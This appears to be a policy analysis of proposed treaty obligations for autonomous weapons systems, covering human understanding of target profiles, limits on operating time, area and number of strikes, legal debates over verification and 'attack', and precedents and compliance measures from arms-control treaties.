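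| Wrong-match rate | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Expected correct matches | Expected wrong matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.2 |
| 2% | 10 | 500 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 1% | 10 | 500 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 0.04% | 10 | 500 | 9.5 | 0.2 |

The first two rows describe the same recogniser, but about one match in fifty is wrong on the quiet road and more than half are wrong on the busy road. Engineers would have to make the recogniser fifty times better to bring the busy road's error rate down to the quiet road's, which the commander could get just by choosing the quiet road. Moyes makes the related point that when a munition strikes only once, its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are nearby. The engine-heat weapon would do much worse than the recogniser, because nearly every civilian vehicle with a running engine would match.

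The user must evaluate the context with current information before activating the weapon. An officer who relied on last week's drone footage would probably be in breach if refugees had since started using the road and another flight was possible. Article 36 requires only a "sufficient" evaluation, so an officer who checked that morning and was surprised by a single bus would probably not be in breach.

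A commander who expects ten wrong matches has understood the context and so has met this duty. Any prohibition on the attack would have to come from the rules on distinction and proportionality. But the commander could no longer claim that nobody foresaw the harm.

### Predictable and reliable

Docherty uses the Red Cross's definitions, in which predictability is the degree to which a weapon operates as humans expect and reliability is how consistently it performs. A target-recognition system that always mistakes a certain school bus for a troop carrier is reliable but unpredictable until somebody discovers the mistake. A munition whose fuse fails at random in one out of five launches is unreliable, though an army that knows the failure rate can allow for it when planning.

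This duty would fall mainly on developers and on the officials who approve a weapon. They would have to test it before soldiers receive it, and presumably again after any important software change. Docherty suggested that a treaty could set minimum standards but proposed no figures. A state would then breach the treaty if it issued an untested weapon or one that had failed the standards.

To be useful, a standard would have to specify conditions as well as a pass mark, because the recogniser in the first two rows of the table would get the same score on both roads. It could, for instance, limit the expected number of wrong matches for a given amount of civilian traffic.

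Campaigners and governments disagree about how far simulations can provide the evidence. In March 2026 the Campaign told the expert group that even realistic simulations give only an indication of how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and that more complex weapons cannot be reliably tested this way. Australia considers realistic simulations useful for building confidence in a system, according to a United Nations transcript of the talks. Both may be right, because simulations can find faults cheaply but are poor evidence that none remain. A treaty could therefore treat a failed simulation as a reason to reject a weapon without treating a successful one as enough to approve it.

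### Explaining an attack afterwards

If the engine-heat weapon destroyed a bus, the army would need records of what the sensor detected, which profile it matched, who activated the weapon, and what information that person relied on. Having these records is roughly what "traceable" means. "Explainable" means that somebody can use the records to give a reason that an investigator can follow, in this case that the bus had a warm engine.

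The army would be in breach if it had kept no records, and arguably also if it had complete records from a learned recogniser but could not work out which features of the bus had matched.

Many munitions destroy themselves when they strike, so their sensor data is lost unless they first transmit it over a radio link, which the enemy may be jamming. The Campaign's 2024 submission does not address this problem. States could at least require armies to keep a copy of the software and mission settings, so that investigators could run the recogniser on images of similar buses.

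Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), another statement to the expert group, welcomed draft wording that responsibility cannot pass to machines. This principle is hard to apply without records, because investigators may be unable to tell whether a mistake was the commander's, the tester's or the manufacturer's.

### The March 2026 statement

On 4 March 2026, Lauren Barnard asked the expert group to make these duties legally binding, in Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026). Box IV of the rolling text covered preventing harm throughout a weapon's life, including reviews, testing and bias. It introduced these measures with the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations", which implied that the measures were not legal obligations themselves. Barnard wanted delegates to delete the phrase so that the requirements could become the basis for legal rules.

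Barnard also wanted the drafters to restore four terms from an earlier draft, which had called on states to ensure that the weapons' effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The drafters had since deleted this wording, and Human Rights Watch had objected in January. Barnard argued that nobody can adequately understand a weapon's effects without these four qualities, and suggested Box IV as an alternative place for them.

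The words were back in the draft by June. A later change, recorded in a United Nations transcript, removed "adequate" and required the weapons' effects, as well as their operation, to be predictable. On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Docherty asked states to keep the provisions on all four qualities.

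Removing "adequate" makes the requirement sound stricter, but governments would still have to decide how predictable a weapon must be, because no weapon is completely predictable. The earlier wording's final phrase, "to those responsible for their use", is more valuable because an explanation that satisfies a software engineer may be useless to the officer who has to decide whether to launch the next munition.

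### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Knowing a machine's weaknesses helps only if people act on that knowledge. Recent research on whether they do mostly concerns decision aids, which offer advice that a person can reject.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a nine-country survey that used the same test in 2022.

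In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The advice was wrong in only about half of the trials in these rounds, so wrong advice misled cadets about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret because, judging by the number of trials, it appears to include people who were right from the start and so had nothing to change.

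Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The experimenters had randomised whether the advice was right, so the description of testing had no bearing on its accuracy. Trained users apparently do pay attention to information about testing, as the proposed duty assumes, so an outdated or misleading test report could do serious harm.

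The cadets knew more about AI than the comparison group, but they had also chosen a military career and took the test three years later, so the experiment does not show that training made them more careful.

Civilian research on over-trust in machine advice is also mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found over-trust and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Evidence of over-trust was much weaker, or absent, when experts did something close to their real jobs. This is moderately encouraging for armies, although the experts were not making decisions in combat.

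The duties can also conflict. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Users may therefore watch a weapon less closely if it is more reliable.

The user of an autonomous weapon has to notice the problem before activating the weapon or while they can still recall it. Neither source tested whether users know what would trigger such a weapon. An army could test this cheaply by giving operators the manual, showing them pictures of vehicles, and asking which ones the weapon would attack. Barnard asked states to discuss at which points over-trust could arise in using autonomous weapons, and this test would be a sensible place to start.

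### Does existing law already require all this?

Governments that see no need for new law can point to two existing duties. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, which seems hard to do with a weapon they do not understand. Many states are also legally obliged to review new weapons. Moyes partly concedes the point, calling the duty to understand one's weapons arguably "implicit in existing law".

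In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, identifies four tasks in the duty to verify a target that a machine selects. The attacker must gather information, judge its reliability, decide whether the target is lawful, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one they verified.

The commander of the engine-heat weapon can decide in advance that enemy armoured vehicles are lawful targets, but has no particular vehicle to confirm until the weapon detects one. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the duty when the weapon is activated, and that the weapon has to perform the remaining tasks.

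The Red Cross disagrees. It holds that only humans can determine whether an attack is lawful, so users must be satisfied when they activate a weapon that every possible strike will be lawful. Sari replies in *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), a shorter version of the argument, that this requirement would make every autonomous weapon illegal if applied consistently, because no human can confirm a target that the machine has yet to find. The Red Cross does not want to ban all autonomous weapons.

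Sari's reading gives opponents of a treaty some support, because if the duty to verify continues after launch, existing law already applies to the use of a weapon that verifies targets badly. Sari compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy recognises an enemy radar by the same emissions that make it a target. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, can recognise targets by learned features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends on how closely the two correlate. By the same logic, engine heat is a very poor proxy for "enemy armoured vehicle", and a commander who relied on it in mixed traffic would probably violate existing law.

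But Sari also shows how little the law specifies. The duty to verify requires only feasible effort, and what is feasible depends on factors such as the risk to troops and the availability of reconnaissance. A commander with no drone to spare might do everything feasible and still know little about the traffic on a road. Article 36's proposed rule would bar using the weapon there, because the commander had not sufficiently evaluated the context. This is probably the most important thing the new duties would add, although existing law also forbids commanders to attack on mere suspicion, which narrows the difference.

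Docherty answers the objection by arguing that the existing rules were written for humans by people who did not foresee such weapons, so a treaty would help states apply those rules consistently. Moyes drew up questions for governments that consider the law sufficient, including whether a commander may use a weapon without understanding what besides the intended targets might match its profile. Moyes also noted that states with weapons that might not distinguish military objects from civilian ones had not given the CCW their legal view on using those weapons where the two are mixed.

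Weapons reviews cannot replace an evaluation of the context of an attack, because they take place long before the attack and cannot establish what will be in the target area at the time.

Sari and the campaigners agree that users need to understand these weapons, but disagree about whether relying on a well-tested machine can count as verifying a target. Sari thinks it can, and would even allow a machine to perform all four tasks in some circumstances, if it is good enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. Moyes wants commanders to remain fully responsible for assessing the risk to civilians. Sari has a good case about current law, but this strengthens the argument for new rules, because if the law allows armies to delegate so much to a machine, what they must know about it first matters a great deal.

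### How much understanding is sufficient?

Article 36 deliberately leaves "sufficient" undefined, so that its meaning can be worked out for each weapon. It expects missile-defence systems to meet the standard, because their crews can know what will make the systems fire. An officer who knows only how to switch on a weapon would not meet it. States could share good practice on the cases in between once the treaty exists.

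Experience with the existing duty to verify suggests that states would interpret the word very differently. Sari collects their positions on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief and rules out speculation.

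A numerical threshold would not solve the problem either. If the threshold for matches in the illustrative calculation were "more likely than not", the recogniser would fail on a road with 500 civilian vehicles, where it makes 9.5 correct matches and 10 wrong ones, but pass on a road with 450, where wrong matches fall to nine. Nobody would consider nine wrecked civilian cars acceptable just because the recogniser passed, and proportionality might forbid the attack anyway.

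Sari offers a better test when discussing the four words in the expert group's draft. Under this test, an army should delegate a verification task to a machine only if the operator can anticipate how the machine will perform it and account afterwards for how it did. The test is very close to what the Campaign asked for in 2024, although Sari is sceptical of the phrase "meaningful human control". To apply it, an army could require users to write down before activation what they expect the weapon to hit, including by mistake, and then compare this with what happened.

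Other governments would have trouble checking compliance with these duties, because an army that published what its target recognition system mistakes for a tank would also be telling the enemy how to build a decoy.

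## Limits on time, area and number of strikes

The user of an autonomous weapons system approves the use of force without setting its exact time or place. Article 36, in its policy note of November 2019, calls this gap a "window of uncertainty". A commander who understands the weapon thoroughly and has checked the road it will search can still be wrong by the time it fires, because conditions there may have changed. The proposed limits on time, area and number of strikes would keep the window small.

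### How a judgement goes stale

Suppose an officer watches drone footage at noon, sees only enemy vehicles on a road, and releases a munition that responds to engine heat. At two o'clock the fighting shifts and families start driving out of a nearby town. If the munition is still searching, it may hit one of their cars, even though the officer's judgement was sound at noon.

An object can also lose its military character without moving. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way, but a heat sensor would detect its engine just as easily after the owner gets it back.

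The same thing can happen with an artillery shell, but a shell lands soon after someone fires it. An autonomous weapons system can strike hours, weeks or even months after someone activates it, according to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

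### An illustrative calculation

A simple model separates the effects of area and time. Suppose that civilian objects matching the weapon's target profile are spread evenly, with *d* of them per square kilometre at launch, and that more arrive at a rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour. If the weapon searches an area *A* for a time *T*, the number it could encounter is

N = dA + rAT

The first term counts the objects present at launch, and the second counts later arrivals. The table uses invented values of 0.5 for *d* and 0.2 for *r*.

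| Area | Duration | There at launch | Arrived later | Total | Share that arrived later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km² | 10 minutes | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 6% |
| 4 km² | 6 hours | 2 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 71% |
| 100 km² | 10 minutes | 50 | 3.3 | 53.3 | 6% |
| 100 km² | 6 hours | 50 | 120 | 170 | 71% |

The share of late arrivals, the civilian objects that were absent when the user made the decision, is rT / (d + rT). This share rises with the length of the search but does not depend on the area. With these values, it reaches half after two and a half hours. An army therefore cannot make up for a long search by reducing the area, although doing so puts fewer people and civilian objects at risk.

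The model does not account for convoys, rush hours or vehicles that leave the area before the weapon detects them. It also ignores bystanders near a lawful target and objects whose legal status changes. A munition that flies a narrow track will miss much of what is in its area. N is the number of possible matches, not strikes, so a munition that can strike only once could destroy at most one of the 170 objects.

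Some late arrivals are also predictable. A commander who knows that a market closes at three can expect traffic five minutes later, and the Red Cross wants users to allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes. The 71% figure therefore probably overstates how much a well-informed commander would fail to anticipate.

### What each limit would do

Docherty's 2019 list of components includes limits on delay, duration, area and target type, and Article 36 adds a limit on the number of strikes. Docherty also lists the power to intervene, which in practice is another limit on time.

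The delay between a person's legal assessment and the use of force may begin well before anyone switches the weapon on. If a crew activates a munition an hour after the assessment and lets it search for six hours, its last strike could rely on a judgement seven hours old. Moyes, writing for Article 36, proposes a duty to keep the judgement close enough in time to the attack to remain relevant to its circumstances.

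A short search does not solve this problem if the officer's information is old. In the model's ten-minute search of 4 km², if the footage was an hour old at launch and no vehicle had left since, about 44% of the matching objects would have arrived after it was filmed, compared with 6% if the footage had been live.

A timer, a limited fuel supply, a self-destruct mechanism or a user who recalls the weapon can limit how long it operates. The relevant duration is how long the weapon can apply force on the basis of sensor data, which may be much less than its flight time. Similarly, the relevant area is where it can apply force in this way. A munition might fly 50 km with its targeting function switched off and then search only 4 km², so the manufacturer's stated range is little help in judging whether an army has respected a limit.

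A small area also makes it easier to find out what is there, but Moyes points out that people still have to gather this information. A commander could comply with a limit of one square kilometre without checking what was inside it.

Limiting the number of strikes reduces the damage from a faulty target profile. If each strike had an independent 5% chance of hitting the wrong vehicle, a weapon that made 20 strikes would have a 64% chance of at least one mistake. The mistakes would probably not be independent, since a weapon that misidentifies one bus as a troop carrier is likely to misidentify the next. This strengthens the case for a pause after the first strike or two, so that somebody can check what the weapon hit.

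A fixed limit on strikes suits loitering munitions better than missile defences. A ship under attack by a dozen missiles cannot safely stop firing after six, and the risk to civilians may be low if no aircraft are nearby. Moyes's draft rule allows for this difference because it only requires users to set or control the number of strikes so that they can meet their legal obligations in each attack.

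The Red Cross is stricter on target types than Docherty, who only listed them as something a treaty could restrict. It wants to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, because their legal status is fairly stable. This would exclude the requisitioned vehicle. It would also reduce *d* and *r* in the model, since few civilian objects resemble a warship.

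The Red Cross would also allow the weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. If none were present throughout an operation, *d* and *r* would be zero, and so would N, whatever the area and duration. The limits on time and area are still necessary because they make a claim that civilians are absent believable. Nobody can be confident, for example, that 100 km² of inhabited country will stay free of civilians for six hours.

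### The power to intervene

Existing law obliges attackers to call off or pause an attack, where they feasibly can, once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty has little effect on a user who receives no information after launch, because nothing can become apparent to them. The Red Cross therefore wants autonomous weapons designed so that users can monitor the situation, intervene and switch them off in time. It adds that the existing rules on precautions may require an army to use a different weapon that lets a person intervene, if this is feasible and would reduce civilian harm.

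People are not very good at this kind of supervision. Boulanin and colleagues describe two incidents in 2003 in which American Patriot air-defence systems hit friendly forces. The commander in charge asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

More supervisors might help, but they are expensive. The report cites Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's formula of one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. Ten munitions with one payload each would need 21 people. The formula is only a rough guide for weapons, but any requirement close to it would eliminate the reduction in personnel that autonomy offers. Armies are more likely to have each operator supervise several weapons, in which case an abort button offers less protection than it appears to.

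### What counts as an attack

The legal argument for the limits depends on the meaning of "attack". Distinction, proportionality and most of the rules on precautions apply to attacks, which the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition does not specify when an attack by an autonomous weapons system begins, or whether eight strikes by one weapon are eight attacks or one.

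Some lawyers think the attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues prefer the moment of activation, because anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger from then on. They compare this with mines. In a 1982 survey, military lawyers generally thought that an attack takes place whenever a mine directly endangers a person.

In its legal paper, published in October 2025 and reissued in 2026, the Red Cross similarly treats each engagement of a particular person or object as a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated. On this view, a weapon that destroys eight vehicles in an afternoon has carried out eight attacks, all of which began at activation. The Red Cross acknowledges that views differ, but argues that humans must assess each attack and that activation is their last chance to do so.

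On this basis, the ICRC demands that users be satisfied about every possible strike before they activate the weapon, a demand Sari criticised. The ICRC concludes in the 2026 version that users can do this only under "strict constraints" on the weapon and its surroundings. A longer search or a larger area increases the number of possible strikes the user has to assess in advance, eventually to the point where nobody could honestly claim to have assessed them all.

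This reading prevents a government from relying on a single approval for a week of strikes. It implies that an attack on a truck can begin before the truck leaves its depot, which is a little strange, but mines already work this way. Its larger weakness is that it assumes only humans can make the assessment. If Sari is right that a machine may verify targets after launch, part of the judgement can happen later, and the law limits duration less strictly than the Red Cross believes. A treaty could settle the matter by requiring the limits directly.

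The proportionality rule leaves another loophole. Ten states, including Britain, France and Germany, have declared that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage from the attack "as a whole", not from isolated parts of it. An army might use this to justify a strike that kills many civilians, by counting everything else its weapons destroyed that week as part of the same attack.

The Red Cross answers that even an attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits, and that strikes count together only if they are related. Strikes by loitering munitions on several radars would count together if they were part of an attack on the enemy's air-defence system, but strikes on unrelated trucks would each need their own justification. The test is sensible, but it doesn't limit the size of an attack very well, because an air-defence system can cover a whole country.

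Article 36 warned in 2016 against counting a long operation as one attack. If a month of strikes across a province counted as one attack, the commander would have to weigh the expected civilian harm before knowing which roads, villages or vehicles were involved. The commander could still sign a form stating that the attack was proportionate, but would have hardly any facts to support that judgment. Moyes therefore wants a separate human decision for each attack, and would not let armies merge several military objectives into one.

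### Why the proposals set no numbers

Neither the campaigners nor the Red Cross has proposed a maximum number of hours, square kilometres or strikes. Docherty left the wording to negotiators, suggesting only that a treaty could limit weapons to "certain temporal or geographic parameters", either alongside or instead of rules on understanding and reliability. Choosing between the two seems unwise, since a user who understands a weapon perfectly could still leave it running for a month.

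Moyes thought numerical limits on strikes were "perhaps inevitably arbitrary" given the range of technologies, and general principles were better at that stage. The draft rule on area and duration requires users to control both so that a commander can fulfil the legal obligations that apply to an attack.

Differences between battlefields support this approach. The next table applies the same formula to three settings, again with invented values.

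| Setting | *d* (per km²) | *r* (per km² per hour) | N for 4 km² and 10 minutes | N for 100 km² and 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.8 |
| Desert | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 8 |
| City | 40 | 60 | 200 | 40,000 |

A universal limit of 4 km² and ten minutes would make many weapons useless at sea but still expose 200 civilian objects in the city. The expert workshop behind the report by Boulanin and colleagues worked through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and likewise concluded that no single combination of controls is likely to suit every situation. Moyes took part in the workshop and Brehm reviewed the report, so the workshop's conclusion is not independent support for Article 36's position.

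### Would an open standard constrain anyone?

Moyes's rule can be criticized as circular. It requires users to limit a weapon enough to obey the law, and a government that believes its commanders already obey the law will find their limits sufficient. Under the same wording, one government could allow a weapon to operate for ten minutes and another for ten days.

The rule would still exclude weapons whose area or duration of operation nobody can limit, and it would require somebody to choose a limit before each launch. Negotiators could strengthen it by requiring users to record the limit, the reason for it and the age of the information they relied on. An investigator could then identify a specific fault, such as a commander allowing six hours of operation on the basis of the previous day's footage.

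A treaty could also set numerical limits. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions already has one. To escape the ban, a weapon must, among other conditions, have fewer than ten submunitions. The choice of ten is morally arbitrary, but an inspector can check it by counting. Speed limits are also arbitrary, and road authorities set different ones for towns and motorways. A treaty could likewise set a short maximum operating time for populated areas and a much longer one for the open sea.

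Armies might treat such a ceiling as permission. The open standard would therefore have to apply below the ceiling as well, so that a commander who expected refugees to arrive in five minutes could not justify a ten-minute search by saying it was within the limit. The ceiling would also have to cover the whole operation, because otherwise an army could search 100 km² by releasing 25 munitions, each confined to its own 4 km².

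A combination of this kind seems better than either approach alone. Moyes had good reasons to avoid numbers in 2019, when governments had not agreed on what they were regulating, but a treaty without numerical limits would depend heavily on the good faith of the armies it is supposed to restrain.

Some experts at the workshop objected to permanent limits. They saw time and area limits as a response to poor technology and thought engineers might one day make them unnecessary. The model partly supports this view. If a better recogniser cut the number of matching civilian objects by a factor of 100, the six-hour search of 100 km² would encounter 1.7 of them instead of 170, fewer than the cruder weapon encountered in its small, brief search. But 71% of them would still have arrived after launch. Someone who cares only about the number of mistakes should therefore accept a longer search with the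 better weapon, but fewer mistakes would not justify it to someone who believes a person must judge the actual circumstances of each attack.

Boulanin and colleagues found that both camps accepted controls on the weapon, on its surroundings and on how humans interact with it, at least for now. Negotiators could therefore agree on limits without deciding whether they should be permanent, and let a later meeting of member states revise the numbers.

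### When the enemy jams the link

Remote intervention is least reliable in a war against a capable enemy, who will try to jam the radio link. A treaty that required a permanent link would in practice ban the weapons that armies value because they still work when the link is jammed.

The Red Cross wants users to be able to supervise and deactivate a weapon "to the maximum extent feasible". Where they can't, it wants the weapon to have an effective mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation, so that it stops functioning when it no longer serves the military purpose for which the user launched it. This condition is too vague for a fallback, because a munition sent to destroy enemy trucks arguably serves its purpose for as long as there are enemy trucks.

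Boulanin and colleagues conclude that if the enemy can cut off human supervision by jamming communications, users have to rely more on controls they set before launch, such as narrow target types and a fail-safe that makes the weapon stop, return or destroy itself outside its limits. The risk of jamming is therefore a reason to set firm limits on time and area, although opponents of regulation could present it as a reason to abandon human control altogether.

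Deciding what the weapon should do when its link to the user fails is difficult. If it shuts down at once, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it carries on for the full mission, the user can no longer stop it, even if other vehicles enter the area. Naval powers faced a similar problem with sea mines, and agreed in 1907 that certain mines must become harmless once the user loses control of them.

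A compromise would be to let the weapon keep operating for a short period after it loses contact. In the original example, a weapon that lost its link at launch and switched itself off ten minutes later would encounter about 53 civilian objects in its 100 km², compared with 170 over six hours. The army would keep some ability to fight through jamming, but it would have to make a new judgement and launch again to continue the search.

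Another advantage of time limits over geographic ones is that an internal clock can enforce them without any outside signal. A weapon that relies on satellite navigation to stay inside its area may leave that area if the enemy sends it false signals. A munition that flies at 100 km/h and stops searching after ten minutes can travel at most about 17 km during its search, even if it cannot determine its position.

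## Treaty precedents and checks on compliance

*New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, the October 2020 study by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, looks for a legal model for every element of the Campaign's proposal. Docherty was again the lead writer. The study accepts that no single treaty is a model for the whole proposal, but argues that negotiators could draft a treaty largely from existing models.

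Most of those parts come from treaties that ban an object, whereas the Campaign's duties mostly govern how people use a weapon, so some of the analogies are weaker than the study suggests.

### Models for the general duty

Article 48 of Additional Protocol I obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish "at all times" between civilians and combatants. Article 51 adds detail by forbidding indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, and Article 57 by requiring precautions. The proposed treaty's bans and positive obligations would add detail to a general duty to keep human control in the same way. According to the study, the protocol's drafters were also catching up with technology, because the previous rules, from 1907, predated aerial bombing.

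Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, which requires armies to distinguish between civilians and combatants, is a good analogy for a duty of meaningful human control because it regulates conduct and armies have worked with it for decades. But distinction was already an old principle when the protocol was adopted in 1977, and the protocol defines who counts as a civilian. Meaningful human control would enter treaty law without a long practice or an agreed definition, so negotiators would have to write more of the detail themselves.

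The study's other models for the general duty are less useful. Article 1 of the Arms Trade Treaty sets out aims and, as Human Rights Watch admits, does not strictly create an obligation. The treaties on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions have articles headed "General Obligations", but these list specific rules.

In the study, the general duty is also broader than in the 2019 paper. It would cover algorithmic decision-making throughout the targeting process, which presumably includes software that recommends targets to a human. Article 48 supports this broader scope, because the duty to distinguish applies whatever weapon or software an army uses.

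### Models for the bans

The Mine Ban Treaty covers mines that their victims set off, but not command-detonated mines, which a soldier sets off by remote control. Canada explained in 2002 that a soldier aims such a mine, assesses the situation and deliberately decides to detonate it. Human Rights Watch concludes that human control distinguishes legal mines from banned ones.

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids mines that target people and explode without a human decision. It allows anti-vehicle mines, although nobody controls when those explode either. The treaty is therefore a strong precedent for banning weapons that target people, but a weaker one for banning every weapon that nobody can control.

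For biological and chemical weapons, the study cites a 1969 report by the UN secretary-general, which found that users could control agents in the air only as far as they could predict the weather. The General Assembly then declared the use of these weapons contrary to international law by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions, noting that their effects were often uncontrollable. States adopted a treaty banning biological weapons in 1971 and one banning chemical weapons in 1993. Lack of control helped motivate both treaties, but neither makes it a condition of the ban. For example, it is illegal to kill someone by smearing nerve agent on their door handle, even though the assassin has fairly precise control over the weapon.

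The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more useful model for dual-use technology. It bans toxic chemicals meant as weapons and protects trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. Inspectors can compare the quantity of a substance in a factory with the quantity the factory needs for its declared purpose. They could not do this with target-recognition software, because anyone can copy it in seconds.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a new, dual-use weapon without stopping eye surgeons or armies from using other lasers. It covers lasers designed to blind even if that is only one of their combat functions. A similar phrase in the proposed ban on targeting people would close the loophole for sentry guns built with a second purpose. However, the protocol does not ban development or production, and armies could give up blinding lasers, a niche weapon, more easily than autonomy.

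The precedents for the dignity argument are the weakest. The study relies on human rights treaties and on the preamble to the cluster munitions convention, which recognises the dignity of victims. None of these texts bans a weapon because of how it selects people.

Human Rights Watch also wants the bans to apply to the police, and notes that several weapons treaties apply "under any circumstances". The Chemical Weapons Convention is an imperfect precedent, because it lets police use tear gas, which armies may not use as a method of warfare.

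The study draws on a survey of 36 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and civil society, 64% of which include human control of technology. The idea is common, but the principles are mostly voluntary and were not written for weapons treaties.

### Models for the positive obligations

The study's third chapter offers two main models. One is Article 57 of the protocol, whose precautions include warning civilians where possible and choosing the attack that endangers them least. The other is the Arms Trade Treaty, which requires a government to assess, before exporting weapons, whether the buyer may use them for serious abuses. If an "overriding risk" remains after any safeguards, the government must refuse the sale.

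Article 57 closely resembles the proposed duties, but the resemblance also supports some governments' argument that existing law is sufficient. The Arms Trade Treaty is a better model for procedure. It requires an official to assess a risk against stated criteria before authorizing an export that would be hard to reverse, much as a user would have to evaluate a road before releasing a munition over it. But the official may have weeks to make the assessment, while the user may have minutes. Each government also judges for itself whether a risk is "overriding", just as it would judge whether a user's understanding was "sufficient".

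A closer precedent is how states have applied the Mine Ban Treaty to the Claymore, a mine that sprays fragments in one direction. According to Landmine Monitor's *Claymore-Type Mines* (2004), the treaty permits the mine when a soldier detonates it by command and prohibits it when the victim sets it off, for example with a tripwire. An inspector who finds a Claymore in storage cannot tell how its owner will use it. In 2004, it was still unknown for 68% of the treaty's members whether they kept such mines.

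Landmine Monitor (2006) reports that some governments solved the problem by altering the mine to accept only electric detonation, or by removing and destroying the tripwire parts. Human Rights Watch (2007) reports that the chairs of a treaty committee urged all members to remove these parts permanently, instruct their soldiers and report voluntarily on what they had done. By then 30 members had declared stocks.

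Negotiators could likewise require armies to remove any mode in which a gun selects human targets by itself. Examining the weapon would then partly show whether an army was following a rule about use, although deleted software is easier to restore than a destroyed fuse.

### Who would bear the duties

A treaty binds states, which act through people they employ or regulate. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which is mainly about cyber operations, points out that international law attributes the conduct of a state's organs to the state. A government could not escape responsibility by saying a machine carried out the attack.

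Individual responsibility is harder to establish. The paper describes two gaps: a machine cannot form criminal intent, and a commander who authorised it earlier can deny knowing what it would do. To keep people responsible, the expert group's draft text from September 2026 would require oversight by a "responsible chain of command". Human Rights Watch (2026) wants states to keep this provision.

Gubrud and Altmann, physicists who belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, assigned the duties more precisely in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). A commander without enough information to judge an attack would have to hold fire, and an operator without real control of target selection would have to refuse to use the system. They would not let the commander rely on machine target recognition, which would rule out most of the weapons the Campaign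 wants to regulate. But a less strict treaty could specify who must refuse and when.

Companies do not join treaties, so states would have to regulate developers through national law. Docherty wants that law to include penal sanctions. Such sanctions suit the bans, because a prosecutor could prove that a company had built a gun with a mode that selects people. "Insufficient understanding" would be a poor definition of a crime, so legislators would do better to punish specific failures, such as falsifying a test report or launching a weapon without a time limit. Courts could then apply the law without first deciding how much control is meaningful.

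### Reports, meetings and weapons reviews

Docherty's papers briefly describe the international arrangements for compliance. States would report on their compliance and meet regularly to find gaps in the treaty. In November 2019 the Campaign suggested verification measures or cooperative compliance mechanisms, and by February 2020 it wanted both. The October study does not give details.

Reporting works fairly well for landmines because governments can count them. Landmine Monitor (2020) lists deadlines of four years to destroy stockpiles and ten years to clear mined land. There is no comparable way to measure human control over weapons. A state could still report which autonomous weapons it owns, what modes they have, how it tested them and how it trains their users. Other governments could challenge a report that was false or suspiciously vague.

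Stop Killer Robots' 2022 briefing paper, *Negotiating a Treaty on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that a treaty would also make national weapons reviews more consistent and transparent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes that no state has publicly disclosed a review of an AI-driven cyber tool.

Reviewers also depend on developers. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* explains that design choices, such as whether engineers keep auditable data from simulations and test flights, affect whether a review is feasible. Buyers may have even less information. The Future Society warns that African states often cannot independently verify the software that shapes targeting in weapons they import. It proposes enforceable conditions in purchase contracts and regional capacity to test whether suppliers meet them.

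*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests registering the exact state of each system's model and tying the weapons review to it. If a navy updated the recognition model in its missile defence system, anyone with access to the register could see that the old review did not cover the new version. This improvement would require little effort and would fit with the ban on target profiles that change without approval. The register would show which version the lawyers had approved, but not how carefully they had examined it.

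### Can anyone see human control?

The main objection to a treaty is that inspectors cannot tell from a weapon's exterior whether a human controls it. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) explains that an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely operated one, and that autonomy may be only a setting.

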